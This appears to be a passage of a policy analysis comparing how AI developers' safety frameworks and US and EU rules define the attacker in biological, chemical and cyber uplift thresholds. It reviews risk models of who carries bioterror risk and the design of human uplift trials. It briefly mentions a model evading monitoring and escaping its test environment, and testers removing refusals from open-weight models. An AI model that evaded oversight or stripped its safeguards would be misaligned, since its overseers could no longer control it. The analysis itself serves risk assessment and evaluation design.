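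New York's RAISE Act doesn't name an actor either. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it brought it close to the California law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

NIST AI 800-1 is voluntary draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Gupta and colleagues found that it mentions "non-experts", in a definition taken from a 2023 executive order, and a "lone actor", in an appendix. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Neither phrase sets a threshold, and a developer could follow the guidance while studying a different adversary.

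### The thresholds side by side

Developers revise these texts often. The dates in the table matter most for Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, whose 2025 wording may have changed in newer versions.

| Text and date | Who, and with what skill | Resources | Baseline | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025), repeated as Tier 2 (2026) | "Novice" with a basic relevant background | Not stated | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful"; enables creation of a known weapon |
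| OpenAI, Critical (2025), repeated as Tier 3 (2026) | An expert, or no human at all | Not stated | Not stated | Enables a highly dangerous new threat, or the model does the work itself |
| Anthropic, lower threshold | People or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Not stated in the threshold | "Significantly help" to obtain and deploy |
| Anthropic, upper threshold (March 2025) | State programmes | Moderate | Not stated in the threshold | "Substantially uplift" |
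| Anthropic, novel weapons (February 2026, revised in May) | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams | Moderate | Not stated in the threshold | Significant help towards damage far beyond COVID-19 |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Skill not stated | Low to medium | Reference scenarios | Additional expected harm at a severe scale |
| Amazon (2025) | "Non-subject matter expert" | Not stated | Other public research and tools | "Material"; enables reliable production and deployment |
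| Meta (actors 2025, baseline 2026) | Low or moderate skill, and high skill, treated separately | Not stated | Textbooks, internet and existing AI | No figure |
| Microsoft (2025), general definition | "An actor" | Not stated | Not stated | "Significant" |
| xAI (2025) | None; the limit concerns the model's answers | None | None | None |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | "Malicious actors" | Not stated | Left to developers | "Significantly" lower barriers or greater impact |
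| California SB 53 (2025) | None | None | Public sources other than AI models | Material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from 2027) | None | None | Close to California's | Close to California's |
| NIST AI 800-1 (2025 draft) | "Non-experts" and a "lone actor", but no threshold | Not stated | Help beyond what is otherwise available | No figure |

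Resources are the most neglected of the five. Only Google DeepMind and Anthropic's upper thresholds mention them, and neither company's threshold defines "medium" or "moderate" in terms of money, staff or equipment. Two testers could give participants budgets of $5,000 and $500,000 and both claim to have followed the same threshold.

### What an earlier comparison missed

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published a comparison of texts from Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and NIST, checking whether each supports the criteria they had chosen for their study. One criterion is that the actor must not be an expert. They found some version of this in most of the texts and concluded that safety frameworks largely require the users in an uplift study to be non-experts.

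That is a fair reading of the lower thresholds. But the comparison was designed to find non-experts, so it had no row for anyone else. It describes OpenAI's framework as being about "novice actors", although the same table in the *Preparedness Framework* also includes an expert. For Anthropic, it lists undergraduates but omits the state programmes the company had added in 2025. A reader who relied on the comparison would think developers agree on the adversary far more than they do.

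Google DeepMind's framework fits least well in Gupta and colleagues' table. They put its "medium resourced" actor in the row for non-experts, but resources and expertise are different things, and a medium-resourced group could easily include someone with a doctorate. The wording they quote also comes from a later version than the 2024 one in their reference list, and the 2024 version had a separate threshold for experts.

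Their comparison is more reliable on the details of the lower thresholds. They noticed, for instance, that OpenAI had downgraded nuclear and radiological risks, and that Meta's and NIST's remarks on reliability concern only cyberattacks. But a developer can't use the comparison to find out which adversaries the frameworks leave out.

### A result that helps only PhD biologists

Suppose a trial finds that an AI model raises the success rate of PhD biologists from 20% to 60% on a realistic set of tasks but leaves novices at 1%. The biologists work alone on modest budgets. Whether this result matters under a given framework or law depends partly on whether the tasks concern a known weapon or a new one. The table covers the two cases separately, on the assumption that an attack would cause enough harm to fall under each text.

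| Threshold | Known weapon | New weapon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | No | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | Yes, if the weapon is dangerous enough |
| Anthropic, lower threshold | No | No |
| Anthropic, state programmes (2025) | No | Not directly, since the biologists have no state behind them |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (February 2026 wording) | No | Possibly, if lone biologists can stand in for a team |
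| Google DeepMind (2025) | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon (2025) | No | No |
| Meta (2025) | Possibly, under its provisions for highly skilled actors | Possibly, under the same provisions |
| Microsoft (2025), general definition | Probably | Probably |
| xAI (2025) | No | No |

The table omits the EU Code and the two state laws because none of them sets a capability threshold that a trial could cross. But they don't exclude help to scientists, so a developer would still have good reason to treat the result as evidence of a risk they cover.

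The left-hand column is the worrying one because a model that tripled trained scientists' success with a known weapon would cross Google DeepMind's threshold and perhaps two others, but neither of OpenAI's and none of Anthropic's. It would have reached Medium under OpenAI's 2023 text. The trained scientist with a known weapon falls into the gap between the novice with a known weapon and the expert with a new one. Chan and colleagues suggest that a similar kind of person could gain most.

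The result does not seem to cross the lower thresholds. OpenAI calls the person being helped a "novice" and contrasts them with an expert, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree as its example of a basic technical background. It would be odd to describe help that only someone with a PhD can use as help to either of them. One could still argue that the result crosses these thresholds, because "anyone with" a basic technical background literally includes PhD biologists and professors.

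A developer might defend the gap by arguing that such scientists are few and could already do much of the work. Whether they are few enough depends on how often people with this training attempt an attack, not on how a threshold is worded. In the example, they could not already do most of the work, since four out of five failed without the model.

The novices' result also calls for caution, because if the trial had only 20 novices in each group, it could easily have missed a gain from 1% to 10%. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. A company that applied the same caution here might rate the model High even though the result looks like no gain.

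### A different adversary for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model High for cyber capability if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. This threshold doesn't specify who uses the model. The *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps most of the wording but adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations". OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't mention novices, whereas its biological threshold concerns what a model does for someone with basic training.

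This makes some sense. A criminal group that can already break into one company's network gains a lot from being able to break into a hundred at once. Growing a pathogen doesn't scale that way, and the first success is the hard part. But the difference affects how to run a study, because individual students would be poor stand-ins for a small organisation, which can divide up the work and may employ experienced hackers.

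Amazon's 2025 framework also names different actors for different threats. For cyberattacks it names a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. For CBRN weapons it names a person who is not an expert. Someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of biology would be at or above the upper limit for eligibility in the study by Gupta and colleagues, so Amazon's typical cyber attacker has roughly as much training in their field as that study allowed in biology, or more.

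OpenAI's Critical level for cyber leaves the human attacker almost nothing to do, so the attacker could be anyone who can state a goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the threshold. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to meet this threshold, and OpenAI didn't need an uplift trial to decide that. Such a trial compares people with and without the model, which makes little sense when the people contribute almost nothing.

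In some of these scenarios, the adversary is the model itself. OpenAI says it set its High cyber threshold partly because a model that could evade monitoring and escape its test environment could undermine the company's control of every other risk. It therefore requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before it uses such a model widely inside the company. It doesn't require these safeguards at its High biological and chemical thresholds, where the danger still depends on a person who wants the weapon.

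## Estimating which kind of actor carries the most risk

A safety framework that covers only novices makes sense if novices account for most of the danger. Checking this requires four estimates for each kind of actor: how many there are, how often each attempts an attack, how often an attempt succeeds and how much harm a successful attack does. Multiplying the four gives the expected harm from that kind of actor. An uplift trial measures only the change in the chance of success, so even a perfect trial can't show which kind of actor is most dangerous.

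The invented model adds two percentage points to a novice's chance of success and 20 to a trained scientist's. If a success by either does equal harm, the help to novices adds more risk than the help to scientists only when novices make more than ten times as many attempts as scientists do.

AI could also change how often people attempt attacks. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes a model that splits the frequency of cyberattacks into the number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes. This separates AI that brings in new attackers from AI that lets existing ones attack more often. A hacker can try again the next day, whereas a biological attempt takes months, so for biology the number of people who ever try probably matters more than how often each one tries.

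### The argument from numbers

The simplest reason to worry about novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if given the chance. There would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but an expected 0.2 among the 200,000 with biology PhDs.

That is a ratio of 1,500 to one, so an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to carry the same risk. If an expert had a 20% chance of success, the risks would be equal when a novice's chance was one in 7,500, and for a difficult biological weapon it could easily be lower.

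A common reply is that the best-known attackers were not novices. Aum Shinrikyo's biologists had graduate degrees, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters had spent his career working on anthrax. These cases are a good reason not to assume that experts and novices are equally likely to want an attack, but we can't estimate the difference from two cases. People also remember these two because the attackers made some progress, while a novice who gave up after two weeks probably left no record. It is also doubtful that whoever posted the anthrax letters wanted to kill millions.

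### How the number of steps changes the likely attacker

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model that accounts for how many obstacles an attacker has to overcome, which neither side of that argument considers. They give each actor a level of "power" drawn from a power-law distribution, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare. An attack consists of several independent steps, and the actor must pass all of them. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, from near zero for the weakest actors to near one for the strongest.

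In symbols, with ∝ meaning "is proportional to":

- Number of actors with power x: n(x) ∝ x^(−a)
- Chance of passing one step: s(x) = 1 / (1 + (c/x)^k)
- Share of successful attacks that come from actors with power x, when there are N steps: ∝ n(x) × s(x)^N

Here a sets how quickly actors become rarer as power rises, c is the power at which an actor has a 50% chance of passing a step, and k sets how steeply that chance rises with power. Other S-shaped curves would work equally well.

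The following example uses invented values (a = 2, c = 30 and k = 1) and assumes that every actor tries once.

| | Weak (power 1) | Middling (power 10) | Strong (power 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Chance of passing one step | 3% | 25% | 77% |
| Share of successes with six steps | Under 0.01% | 11% | 89% |
| Share of successes with three steps | 14% | 66% | 19% |
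| Share of successes with two steps | 60% | 36% | 3% |

The attacker is likely to be one of the 10,000 weak actors if an attack takes two steps, but the single strong actor if it takes six.

This is because an advantage at each step multiplies. A middling actor is about eight times as likely as a weak one to pass a given step, so it is more than 200,000 times as likely to pass six steps, which easily outweighs being 100 times rarer. With only two steps, it is about 60 times as likely to pass both, which is not enough to make up for its rarity.

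Cutting the number of steps from six to two also raises the expected number of successful attacks in the example from about 0.2 to 17. An AI system that took over whole steps would therefore increase the total risk and shift it towards weak, numerous actors. For this reason, Sandberg and Nelson recommend making sure that the steps are difficult enough and that actors can't easily bypass them.

Like any ranking of adversaries on a single scale, the model reduces each actor to one number. It also assumes that the steps are independent, but somebody who has passed one difficult step is probably unusually able or persistent, and so more likely to pass the next.

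### When one step is much harder than the others

In practice, some steps are harder than others, and Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest step is then the main limit on what actors can do.

A hard step raises strong actors' share of successful attacks only if they are disproportionately better at passing it. If the two-step example had an extra step that everyone passed one time in a thousand, successful attacks would become a thousand times rarer, but each actor's share of them would stay the same. Suppose instead that the strong actor passes the extra step 10% of the time, a middling actor once in 10,000 tries and a weak one once in 100 million. The strong actor's share then rises from 3% to 99%, and it would fall only to 91% if AI removed both of the original steps.

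Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that an engineered organism could cause a global catastrophe only if it spread by itself and was new to the people defending against it. The paper adds that nobody can calculate from an organism's design how it will spread, because that depends mostly on the hosts and surroundings it meets. The only way to find out is to test it in the real world or something very close to it, because laboratories are designed to exclude the complications that matter.

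Montague estimates that this testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, and doubts that AI can help much because the obstacle is a lack of data rather than a lack of intelligence. On this view, only a well-resourced actor who set out to do harm could produce such an organism, so governments should concentrate on detecting large secret programmes instead of restricting what huge numbers of people can buy or learn.

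Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who, according to the paper, found that weak actors together account for most of the danger. In their abstract, Sandberg and Nelson make the more qualified claim that a strong actor is the likely perpetrator and that weak actors overtake strong ones only as the number of steps falls. The disagreement is therefore about whether biotechnology has removed enough steps for that to happen. According to Montague, Sandberg and Nelson also noted that one much harder step might overturn their conclusion.

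I find Montague's argument fairly convincing for new organisms that could cause a global catastrophe, but much less convincing for anything smaller. A known agent could exceed the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's law without anyone predicting how a new one would spread. Montague replies that known diseases are less threatening because doctors already have tests, treatments and sometimes vaccines for them. That would limit the damage, but perhaps not to fewer than 50 casualties. Montague also bases the estimate of how hard the testing is on judgement, not measurements.

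### A model with real groups of people

The invented actors above show how the risk could shift, but not where it is now. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, gives numerical estimates for real groups. It covers one scenario, in which a lone attacker makes a known virus and starts an epidemic. "Lone" includes groups of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and an epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths within three years.

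Righetti divides potential attackers worldwide into people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. For each group, the model multiplies the number of people who could afford the equipment by the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share who would overcome practical challenges such as avoiding the police, and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.

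In the main AI scenario, a trial has found that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of STEM graduates who complete the laboratory work within three months, and a panel of judges has rated AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Righetti changes the inputs as follows.

| Input | PhD biologists | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
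| Could make the virus, before AI help | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make the virus, with AI help | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, before AI help | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI help | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is about 20% for every group. The annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

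The laboratory success rates are informed guesses, because Righetti knew of no public experiment on how well non-experts do this kind of work. An earlier expert panel gave novices up to a 5% chance of success and highly skilled individuals 55–75%. After adjustment for people giving up, Righetti's own survey of biosecurity experts implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for PhD biologists.

The group's success rate depends a good deal on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumes that of those who put in a month's work, about a third would last three months and only 8% would last a year. In the survey, about 85% of the STEM graduates' successes come from people who keep going for at least six months. An AI system would therefore have to help people within the first few months, before most of them quit, to raise the group's success rate much.

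The row on practical obstacles stays the same, even though AI helps with planning, because Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel out. People get better advice, but those who now pass the laboratory stage are less exceptional than the few who passed it before.

### Which way to read one row

The row on practical obstacles needs checking before anyone uses it to compare groups. Righetti's summary table describes it as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", and gives 67% for PhD biologists and 33% for the others. Read literally, this makes trained biologists twice as likely as amateurs to be stopped. But Righetti argues in the text that PhD biologists would find these obstacles easier, because they have more plausible reasons for what they are doing. Another table in the report labels the row a success rate and gives the figures used above.

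The totals also fit better if the row gives the share who get through. The table below compares Righetti's published results with the product of the inputs under each reading of the row. The two can't match exactly, because Righetti's totals come from simulations and the report gives slightly different inputs in different places.

| Result | Published | If the row gives the share who get through | If it gives the share who are stopped |
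|---|---|---|---|
| People who could do it, before AI help | 89,000 | 124,000 | 307,000 |
| People who could do it, with AI help | 981,000 | 1.1 million | 3.1 million |
| Annual probability, before AI help | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.18% |
| Annual probability, with AI help | 1.05% | 1.13% | 2.67% |

The probability before AI help is close on either reading of the row, but the other three results are far too high if the row gives the share who are stopped. The label is therefore almost certainly a mistake.

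### Each group's share of the risk

Righetti doesn't report how much of the risk comes from each group, so the figures below are calculated from the inputs, using the corrected reading.

| Group | Annual probability before AI help | Share | Annual probability with AI help | Share | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD biologists | 0.12% | 74% | 0.23% | 21% | 12% |
| STEM graduates | 0.03% | 20% | 0.69% | 61% | 68% |
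| Everyone else | 0.01% | 7% | 0.21% | 18% | 20% |

Without AI help, PhD biologists account for about three quarters of the risk, although they make fewer than 2% of the attempts. AI help doubles the risk from PhD biologists, but their share of the total falls to a fifth because the risk from STEM graduates grows 22-fold. An individual PhD biologist is then about 45 times as dangerous as an individual STEM graduate, down from 500 times. That is no longer enough to offset the number of STEM graduates, who outnumber PhD biologists by more than 130 to one.

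If the row gave the share who are stopped, STEM graduates would carry 49% of the risk before AI help and 75% of the increase. They therefore account for most of the increase on either reading of the row, but the finding that PhD biologists currently carry most of the risk depends on which reading is right.

People without a STEM degree contribute only a fifth of the increase, although they outnumber STEM graduates ten to one. On these figures, the person to worry about has some technical education but isn't an expert. Anthropic's lower threshold describes a similar person, but OpenAI requires a relevant background, which would exclude many of Righetti's 20 million. The model gives a microbiology graduate and a mathematics graduate the same chance of success, so it can't show whether the excluded people matter.

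### How much depends on who would try

An uplift trial of STEM graduates could test only one of the changes in Righetti's AI scenario, the rise in their laboratory success rate from 1% to 11%. If only that rate changes, the annual probability rises from 0.16% to 0.47%, about a third of the full increase. The rest comes from assuming that AI also helps the other two groups in the laboratory and that more people try.

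The assumption about how often people make attempts has a large effect on the estimate. Righetti doubles the attempt rate for STEM graduates, reasoning that people are more willing to try something when they think it will work, and the tables double it for everyone else too. Without the doubling, the probability with AI help would be 0.68% instead of 1.13%, but STEM graduates would still account for 60% of the increase.

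Whether doubling is too much or too little depends on why biological attacks are so rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a forum post, attributes their rarity mostly to the limits of technology. Its author believes that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. If that is right, attempts could far more than double as the work gets easier. But Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* points out that AI's help with planning and operations also makes other attacks easier, including bombings. Somebody who wants to kill people may well still choose a bombing if both kinds of attack become easier.

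The evidence on attempt rates is thin, and Righetti's final figure for STEM graduates, 0.03 attempts per million people a year, is a judgement. Righetti started from a handful of past cases, which suggested a rate of roughly 0.01, and compared this with plots to assassinate US presidents, which gave about 0.1. Some survey respondents gave estimates as high as 100, but Righetti suspected they had misread the question.

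Righetti also assumes that PhD biologists are ten times as likely to try as STEM graduates. They are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to expect success, and the suspect in the anthrax case was a PhD biologist. If PhD biologists were only as likely to try as STEM graduates, their share of the risk before AI help would fall from 74% to 22%.

### What the reviewers thought

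Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Each range is a 90% interval, which the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The table gives the reviewers' median answer for each figure.

| Annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker | Before AI help | With AI help |
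|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| All reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Subject experts only | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |

The experts expected a smaller effect than Righetti did. They thought the number of capable people would rise from 75,000 to 350,000 and the probability would triple. Righetti expected the number to rise from 89,000 to 981,000 and the probability to rise sevenfold.

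The similar medians only weakly support the model. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning, which probably pulled their answers towards those estimates. They also disagreed so much that some of their ranges for the same input didn't overlap. Righetti's own range with AI help starts at 0.15%, which is the central estimate without AI help.

Righetti's model uses the same chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the same number of deaths per epidemic, for every group. Uncertainty about these two numbers therefore makes the total less certain but doesn't affect each group's share of it. Several reviewers, however, thought that the chance of an epidemic varies with the attacker's training. If PhD biologists are more likely to turn an attack into an epidemic, as Montague's argument suggests, the model understates their share.

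Attempt rates affect the shares directly. Righetti's range is 0.03 to 3 per million for PhD biologists and 0.003 to 0.3 per million for STEM graduates. Raising only the PhD biologists' rate to the top of its range would make their share of the risk much larger than that of STEM graduates, even with AI help. The model therefore gives a reason to study STEM graduates, but it can't justify ignoring experts.

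Expected deaths also depend on how dangerous the viruses are. In a further scenario, AI also helps to identify more dangerous viruses. The number of people who could carry out an attack stays at 981,000 and the probability rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. An uplift trial that counted how many participants completed a known task would not capture this increase.

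### The groups and states that the model omits

Righetti deliberately leaves out terrorist organisations, states and weapons that don't spread from person to person. Neither of the best-known non-state biological attackers would count, because Aum had too many people working on its weapons and anthrax doesn't spread between people.

Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has more room to make a difference. That is a sensible way to choose a subject, but the results are not evidence that loners are more dangerous than groups, because Righetti did not compare the two.

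A rough calculation suggests that the omission could matter a lot. The earlier expert panel that Righetti cites gave a "somewhat capable" group a 40–50% chance of producing a pandemic virus. Suppose the true figure is 45%, and that such a group would overcome the practical obstacles as often as Righetti's PhD biologists and have the same 20% chance of starting an epidemic. Each attempt would then have about a 6% chance of causing one. One attempt every 37 years would equal the entire risk from lone attackers before AI help, and one every five years would equal their risk with AI help. The panel's estimate may be too high, since Aum failed with bacteria. But even if the chance were a tenth as high, one group attempt every four years would match the present risk from more than 200 million individuals.

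State programmes fit the model even less well. Montague notes that weapons developers have often preferred agents that don't spread, such as anthrax, because they are easier to control. A state might therefore gain a great deal from AI without increasing the risk of a deliberate epidemic. States can also cause harm by accident, as the Soviet Union did when anthrax leaked from a facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979. The risk of accidents depends on how many programmes exist and how carefully they are run, so AI could increase it if it made one more government think a programme was worth starting.

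## Turning the chosen actor into a study: participants, tools and controls

Nobody can recruit real terrorists for an experiment, so every uplift trial relies on stand-ins. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of AI's effect on human performance. The interviewees said the students, professionals and scientists who take part differ from real attackers in motives and constraints. A trial can still be informative if its designers match the stand-ins and their working conditions to a particular adversary.

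### A worked case

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a pre-release model helped people with a little scientific training to plan CBRN attacks. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants, although the group sizes in their results add up to 531. Each participant wrote a plan for one type of weapon, in one of three groups:

- The control-only group planned for six hours with an ordinary search engine.
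- The treatment-only group planned for six hours with the model.
- The crossover group planned for six hours with the search engine, then came back for four hours to revise their plans with the model.

The study used the three groups to estimate two kinds of uplift. "Generative" uplift is the model's help in writing a plan from scratch, and "revisionist" uplift is its help in improving an existing one.

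Technical experts graded the science, and experts on terrorism and organised crime graded the practical side. Each plan had at least two graders of each kind, who didn't know whether its writer had used the model. Facilitators removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me" before grading.

Uplift counted as material only if, on at least one measure, the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10% of the measure's range. Both conditions had to hold for generative and for revisionist uplift.

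| Domain | Minimum training | Maximum training | Model's help rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | Unfinished degree in the field | 69% | No |
| Biological | One in microbiology, cell biology or similar | Unfinished degree in the field | 19% | No |
| Radiological | One that covers radiation | Unfinished physics degree with nuclear or radiological coursework | 68% | Yes |
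| Nuclear | None | Two courses covering nuclear science | 26% | No |

Only the radiological domain showed material uplift. The developer then trained the model against the problem and updated its content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Judging uplift by reading a model's answers can be misleading. In the chemical domain, graders rated 69% of the help as expert-level, but the plans still didn't improve enough to pass.

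The three negative results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the double test is hard to pass when the starting probability is low. When graders estimate a probability, 10% of the range means ten percentage points. Technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. Even if they had given the plans written without the model no chance, the gain would have been only seven points, so the model could have tripled the estimated chance and still failed the test.

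Requiring both kinds of uplift makes the test even stricter. An attacker needs only one, and in at least one domain the two moved in opposite directions. For the radiological domain, the written results report significant uplift only in plans written from scratch, but the summary table marks the domain as passing the full test.

The revisionist estimate has the opposite weakness. The control-only group went home after the first session, so nobody revised a plan without the model. Any improvement by the crossover group could therefore have come partly from four more hours of work.

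The graders also disagreed widely. Technical experts put the chance that the biological plans would cause mass casualties at 2.6%, while experts on terrorism and crime put it at about 20%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which was below their 4% threshold, but the average of the two would have been well above it.

### Skill: the floor and the ceiling

Gupta and colleagues assumed that people without any training can't act on a model's guidance. They could have tested part of this assumption by including such people in the study, since participants only had to write plans.

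Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another trial, in which 20 people with no background in science or technology had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus using only an AI model. Seventeen scored zero, two scored about 4 and 10, and one scored 56. This suggests that the assumption is right for most people, though perhaps not for everyone.

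The minimum education requirement was also very low. Participants needed only one college-level course, and advanced secondary school classes counted. An attacker with a few months to spare could take such a course, so excluding people who haven't taken one excludes little of the threat. The nuclear scenario had no minimum because it was about smuggling material, which no ordinary course teaches.

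The ceiling on participants' expertise is harder to defend because it rests on the claim that people above it "already possess sufficient knowledge" to plan or carry out an attack. In biology, the people above it include anyone who has finished a degree.

Most biology graduates very probably could not carry out a biological attack. Righetti's survey of biosecurity experts implied that only about 11% of PhD biologists could make a virus in the laboratory, and Aum's graduate scientists failed with bacteria. Someone like Bruce Ivins, who had worked with anthrax for years, is more likely to be capable of an attack, but very few people have that experience.

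Even specialists can learn from a model. Reflection AI reports that virology experts correctly answered 21% of a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, while its Beam model answered 52%. According to a post published by METR, which evaluates AI models, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. These results make it hard to assume that experts would gain nothing from AI, although they don't prove that experts would succeed more often with it, because answering questions is not laboratory work.

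Gupta and colleagues also argue that safety frameworks are about people whom a model newly enables, but those people include a scientist who would have failed alone and succeeds with the model.

Zhang describes an adversary whom this ceiling would exclude: a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has less than $1,000 and can use a shared university laboratory for several months. Zhang suggests using PhD students or postdoctoral researchers as stand-ins and testing planning more than recall, because the adversary knows the science but faces practical obstacles. The negative biological result from Gupta and colleagues gives almost no information about this adversary.

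### Individuals or teams

Each "red team" in the study by Gupta and colleagues was a single person, which fits a lone attacker. To represent a group, Zhang suggests several sessions in which participants divide up the work.

Testing teams takes more participants because each team produces only one result. Sixty people working alone give 60 results, but in teams of four they give 15. It is also hard to predict whether a team would gain more or less from the model than an individual would. It might gain less because a colleague already knows what the model would provide, or more because the model supplies the one skill the team lacks.

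### Budget and persona

Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios played a lone "incel" attacker with $7,500. A one-page profile described the attacker's life and path to extremism. The budget is realistic for a lone terrorist. Zhang cites a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Aum spent far more, about $69 million in 2026 dollars on its sarin programme by Zhang's estimate.

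Researchers can set the adversary's budget in a planning exercise just by telling participants what to assume. But in a wet-lab trial the researchers supply the equipment, so the participants represent people who already have a laboratory, regardless of what the stated adversary can afford.

Gupta and colleagues decided that an incel attacker wouldn't plausibly seek a nuclear weapon, so they made the attacker in the nuclear scenario a smuggler with an apocalyptic ideology and $75,000. That is sensible, but it makes the nuclear result hard to compare with the others. They conclude that uplift depends on the type of weapon, but the attacker, budget, task and entry requirements also changed in the nuclear scenario.

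Every scenario also specified the weapon and the target. The study therefore couldn't measure any help the model might give in choosing them.

### Time and motivation

Real attackers usually take much longer than six hours. Zhang cites 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, half of which took more than about three months to plan. Gupta and colleagues told graders to allow for this difference and not to mark down a plan for using brief notes.

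That helps, but it can't show what participants would have achieved with more time. A model writes quickly, which is a large advantage in a six-hour session and a smaller one over three months. But people need time to learn to use a model well. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. Researchers can train participants, select people with the right experience or, as Gupta and colleagues did, balance the groups.

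Paid volunteers may also give up sooner than someone committed to an attack. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that incentives may have "a dramatic effect" on performance. It suggests matching pay to participants' skills and possibly adding bonuses for reaching milestones.

Bonuses could also tempt people in the comparison group to use AI secretly, which is much easier than obtaining an experimental drug in a medical trial. Interviewees told Paskov and colleagues that researchers can monitor participants, lend them restricted laptops and offer an amnesty afterwards. Under the amnesty, people who admit to cheating face no penalty, and the researchers can exclude their data.

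### Model safeguards on or off

Researchers can test a model as customers will receive it, or a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The right choice depends on how the adversary could get around a refusal. Zhang recommends matching the testers' effort to the adversary's technical skill. Someone who only knows how to use a chatbot might reword the request, while an expert could retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

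Zhang's own example is unclear on this point. The matrix puts the radicalised researcher in the tier of people who run their own models, but the text describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer chatbots. A person who runs models could download one with the safeguards already removed, whereas a chatbot user would be more likely to meet refusals.

If a model stays on the developer's servers, testing it with and without refusals shows how much protection the safeguards provide. The version without refusals matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer can't stop people from removing the refusals.

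### What the comparison group gets

Changing the comparison condition can completely change a result, even with the same model and participants. One interviewee gave Paskov and colleagues the example of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, so its measured effect depends on whether the comparison group keeps autocomplete. The figures below are invented.

| Comparison group's tools | Success in the comparison group | Success with the new model | Uplift in percentage points |
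|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 4% | 16% | 12 |
| Search engine and advice from people | 10% | 19% | 9 |
| Search engine and a rival AI model | 15% | 16% | 1 |

The first row measures what AI adds to ordinary tools, while the last measures what one model adds when another is already available, which is often called marginal risk.

Reflection AI measured marginal risk before it released Beam as an open-weight model. Its trial had 20 participants: ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. No group worked without AI. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but most of the difference came from one Kimi K3 user who scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1.

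Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial gives this some support even without a no-AI group. Scores couldn't fall below zero, so average total uplift in this sample can't have exceeded 0.4 points for Beam or 6.6 for Kimi K3. But ten people per model are far too few to settle the matter. Most people would call uplift material if it let even one novice in ten write a good plan, and if one of the ten Kimi K3 users does very well, the true share could be below 1% or above 40%.

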